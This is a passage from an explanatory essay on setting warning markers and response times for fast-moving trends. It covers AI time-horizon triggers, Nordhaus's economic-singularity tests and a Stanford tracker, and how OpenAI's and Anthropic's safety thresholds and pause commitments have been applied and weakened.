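This is more than $20 million only if *q* is above 52%, so even permanent damage does not always justify acting at once. But if losing the wells would cost $1 billion, the formula becomes 9 + 291*q*, and building now is better whenever *q* is above about 4%.

The town can also prepare while it waits. Suppose the possible loss is $1 billion and *q* is 10%. Building now costs $20 million, and waiting has an expected cost of about $38 million. If spending $2 million on extra test wells and a finished design reduces *q* to 1%, the total expected cost of waiting falls to about $14 million. Hanson's advice works best when, as here, preparation is cheap and makes a late warning much less likely.

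Acting early can be irreversible too. The town can't get its $20 million back if the salt stops rising, and a government that bans a useful technology can't give people back the years they spent without it.

### How to set a marker

A marker should be tied to whatever would cause the large change, and it should be measurable, so that people can't argue for months about whether the trend has crossed it. Nee (2024), in *Non-Linearities and Futures Thinking*, imagines a bar with 100 possible customers, each of whom has a 50% chance of coming in any week. If 60 or more turn up, the crowd annoys people, and each customer's chance of coming falls to 40% the following week.

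This happens after fewer than 3% of ordinary weeks, so a bartender who tracks average attendance will see almost no sign of it. Nee suggests listening for complaints about crowding as attendance nears 60. Those complaints are a good marker because annoyance is what keeps people away. (In his simulation attendance twice collapsed to about 30, but the usual result of his rule would be about 40.)

A marker must also appear early enough for people to respond. If a quantity doubles every *d* months and a response takes *L* months, the quantity will double *L*/*d* times before the response is ready. The response therefore has to start when the quantity reaches

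trigger = danger level ÷ 2^(*L*/*d*).

Suppose a government decides it needs new safeguards in place before the time horizon of AI systems reaches a work-month, or 167 hours. If the safeguards take 12 months and horizons double every four months, there will be three doublings in that time. The government therefore has to start when horizons reach 167 divided by 8, or about 21 hours. If horizons double every seven months, it can wait until they reach about 51 hours.

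| Doubling time | Trigger, 6-month response | Trigger, 12-month response | Trigger, 24-month response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 53 hours | 17 hours | 1.6 hours |
| 4 months | 59 hours | 21 hours | 2.6 hours |
| 7 months | 92 hours | 51 hours | 16 hours |

In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra's reported horizon was a working week, or about 40 hours, already above the 21-hour trigger. At the seven-month rate, horizons would have passed 51 hours by about mid-November. So a government that wanted this protection and needed a year to arrange it should already have started, whichever rate is right.

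A marker is useless if nobody can reliably measure whether it has been reached. For most of 2026, METR considered its measurements of horizons above 16 hours unreliable, so nobody could have said with confidence whether an AI had passed 21 hours, let alone 51. The government could have used the 80% horizon instead, which is a quarter to a fifth as long. The 21-hour trigger would then have been four or five hours, which METR's tasks could measure.

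Measurement takes time as well. If researchers publish new figures only every three months, the trend may cross the trigger just after an update, so *L* should be 15 months instead of 12. That lowers the trigger from 21 hours to 12. If the true value could be twice the measured one, the trigger should also be halved, to 6 hours.

The formula also assumes that the doubling time stays constant. Suppose the next doubling takes four months and each later one takes three-quarters as long as the one before. Almost five doublings then fit into 12 months, and the trigger falls to about six hours. Anyone who thinks growth may speed up should use the shortest plausible doubling time.

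Earlier triggers cause more false alarms. If a trend has a 20% chance of stalling at each doubling, it will reach the danger level only 51% of the time after a trigger set three doublings below that level, and 26% of the time after one set six doublings below. People who need two years to respond would therefore be acting mostly on false alarms, and they may stop acting. Drafting laws and training inspectors in advance shortens the response time *L*, so the government can set a higher trigger and still respond in time.

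For a falling quantity, the level at which to act is the danger level multiplied by the same factor, not divided by it. If world population halved every 62 years, and a group of countries wanted to keep it above 5 billion with policies that take 30 years to work, they would have to start those policies when the population was about 7 billion. That is only 1.4 times the danger level, compared with a factor of eight for AI, even though the response takes 30 times as long.

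### Nordhaus's tests for a singularity

An *economic singularity* is a point after which improvements in computing and AI make economic growth keep accelerating. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2021) used economic theory to work out how ordinary statistics should change as a singularity approached, so his tests are markers tied to a cause.

The long-run effects of cheaper computing depend on how easily computers and other capital can replace people. If the price of computing halves and firms respond by buying three times as much, their spending on it rises by 50%, as should happen if computers are good substitutes for workers. If firms buy only 50% more, their spending falls by 25%, and the work that computers can't do makes up a growing share of costs. Computing could then become almost free without transforming the economy.

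A summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, *[Link post] Are we approaching the singularity?*, lists the six tests.

| Quantity | Expected as a singularity approaches | What Nordhaus found |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth | Speeds up | Slowing |
| Capital's share of income | Approaches 100% | Rising by about 0.5% a year |
| Price of capital goods | Falls quickly | Falling slowly, apart from computers |
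| Stock of capital compared with output | Rises | Falling slowly |
| Information's share of capital | Becomes dominant | Rising, but over 100 years away |
| Wage growth | Speeds up | Slowing |

Only the two shares passed, and barely. Nordhaus extrapolated both and found they would take about a century to reach the levels associated with a singularity, so he concluded that it was not near. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites his result alongside a survey of economic models by Trammell and Korinek, in which AI can raise growth dramatically under a range of assumptions. The models show what could happen if machines replaced labour, while Nordhaus was checking whether this had already begun.

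The extrapolation is the weakest part of his argument because it extends a slow linear trend for a hundred years, although the theory he was testing predicts that growth will speed up. One participant in the forum discussion also objected that he had used a small amount of fairly short-term data, but still thought the tests counted against a singularity soon. The participant said that the chance of one by 2100 would probably be below 50% based on economic arguments of this kind alone.

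Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* updates the tests every month for the United States. It keeps three of Nordhaus's indicators (productivity growth, the share of capital and the share of information capital) and adds others, such as interest rates and electricity generation. It drops the ratio of capital to output because the theory doesn't settle whether a rise or a fall would be the warning sign. Machines might accumulate before they raise output much, which would push the ratio up, but once they could run the economy by themselves, each machine would probably produce more and the ratio would fall.

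The lab compares each indicator's average over the past year with simulations in which its trend went flat in 2010. A result in the top 5% of simulations counts as strong evidence of a transformation, and one in the next 15% counts as mild evidence. A result in the bottom 20% counts as evidence against it. The middle column below shows how many of the 12 indicators would fall into each group by chance, on average.

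| Rating | Expected by chance | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Strong evidence | 0.6 | 2 |
| Mild evidence | 1.8 | 4 |
| Neutral | 7.2 | 6 |
| Contradictory | 2.4 | 0 |

More indicators point towards a transformation than chance would produce, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. The two strong indicators, capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets, have only kept rising as before, and the lab's method deliberately counts that persistence as evidence. Growth in output and productivity, which matters most, was neutral. The lab saw "no decisive evidence" of a transformation. Only the rating for real interest rates had changed since the lab's June update, from neutral to mild.

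These markers are measurable and tied to a cause, but they may come too late. An AI that sped up its own development inside one company would hardly affect national statistics until other firms used it. A one-year average also lags behind a trend that doubles every four months. The lab chose direct measures of economic impact over earlier but more speculative signs, which lowers the risk of a false alarm but makes a warning more likely to come late.

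There can also be a good case for preparing when the markers are neutral. On 13 July 2026, less than two weeks after this update, Stanford Digital Economy Lab announced that sixteen Nobel laureates had joined "We Must Act Now", a call to prepare for AI's economic transformation.

### The developers' own thresholds

AI developers have set warning markers for themselves and promised a response to each. Under its voluntary safety rules, the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI rates how dangerous a model's abilities could be. The levels that matter for cybersecurity are High and, above it, Critical. OpenAI first treated a new model as High in February 2026, as a precaution, according to its system card for GPT-5.3-Codex.

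In August, OpenAI had preliminary evidence that Astra might be Critical, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. It tightened its security and monitoring before the evidence was conclusive, which is how an early marker should work. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the new monitoring adds about 20% to the compute needed. When training compute grows fivefold a year, that increase equals about six weeks of growth.

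OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and began releasing Astra two days later, with its most advanced cyber abilities restricted. The rating had gone from High to Critical in less than seven months. If OpenAI had waited for the High rating before starting work on safeguards, any that took seven months or more to build would have been late.

In November OpenAI released another Critical model, GPT-6 Cyber, to a small group of vetted customers. The model had helped OpenAI's researchers develop working exploits for 948 weaknesses in Linux, 588 of them previously unknown, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating*. Giving defenders the tool first may well be sensible, but in practice the Critical rating has determined who gets a model and under what safeguards, not whether OpenAI releases it. Anyone who relies on a marker should therefore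 find out what will happen when the trend crosses it.

Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy was stricter. It defined levels of capability and the protections each would require. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put the protections in place before reaching the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic's promise to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models".

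Version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, more flexible responses replaced the automatic stop. One executive said it made no sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead".

The company has since done some of what it no longer promises to do. In October it announced plans for a policy framework on the pace of AI development, due by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). On 30 November it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up, according to Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026).

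That is a narrower step than the one it promised in 2023. Pausing general release protects the public from misuse of the new models, but does not by itself stop the company from training them or using them in its own research. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), still calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", though he wants to slow it down and says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI could not be built safely.

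### How a promised response weakens

A promise to stop is easiest to make when the marker is far away. Suppose a company earns $100 million a month from AI and promises to stop selling it once its capability has doubled three times. If revenue doubles each time capability does, the company will be earning $800 million a month by then. It will also have more employees, investors and customers who want it to continue. This is Collingridge's dilemma within a single company. It is also a commitment problem, because the company can rewrite its own promise.

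Competition makes this worse. If two rivals both stop for six months, neither loses much ground to the other, but if only one stops, it may lose its customers and the danger may arrive anyway. A company can reasonably say, as Anthropic in effect did, that stopping alone is pointless if it doesn't prevent the danger. But competition was just as foreseeable in 2023, so a company whose promise depended on its rivals' behaviour should have said so from the start.

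A promised response can weaken even if its wording stays the same. A company that runs its own tests can choose easier ones or interpret a borderline result in its own favour. It can also meet a vague promise of "adequate safeguards" by deciding that its existing ones are adequate.

Each of these weaknesses has a partial remedy. Outside evaluators can decide whether a model has crossed the marker. Companies can promise to stop if their main rivals do too, which removes the fear of stopping alone. A promise to take several small steps at successive markers is easier to keep than a promise to take one large step at the end. Laws can bind every company in a country, and Amodei now proposes legislation that would require audits, embedded outside evaluators and limits on how fast AI may improve itself. But legislation takes time to pass, and *L* has to include that time.

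People who rely on a company's marker need to watch the company's policy as well as the technology. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026, about one every five weeks. It would help if companies had to give a year's notice before weakening a promise. Under that rule, Anthropic's original commitment to pause would have stayed in force until February 2027, and governments would have had that year to decide whether to replace it with a law.
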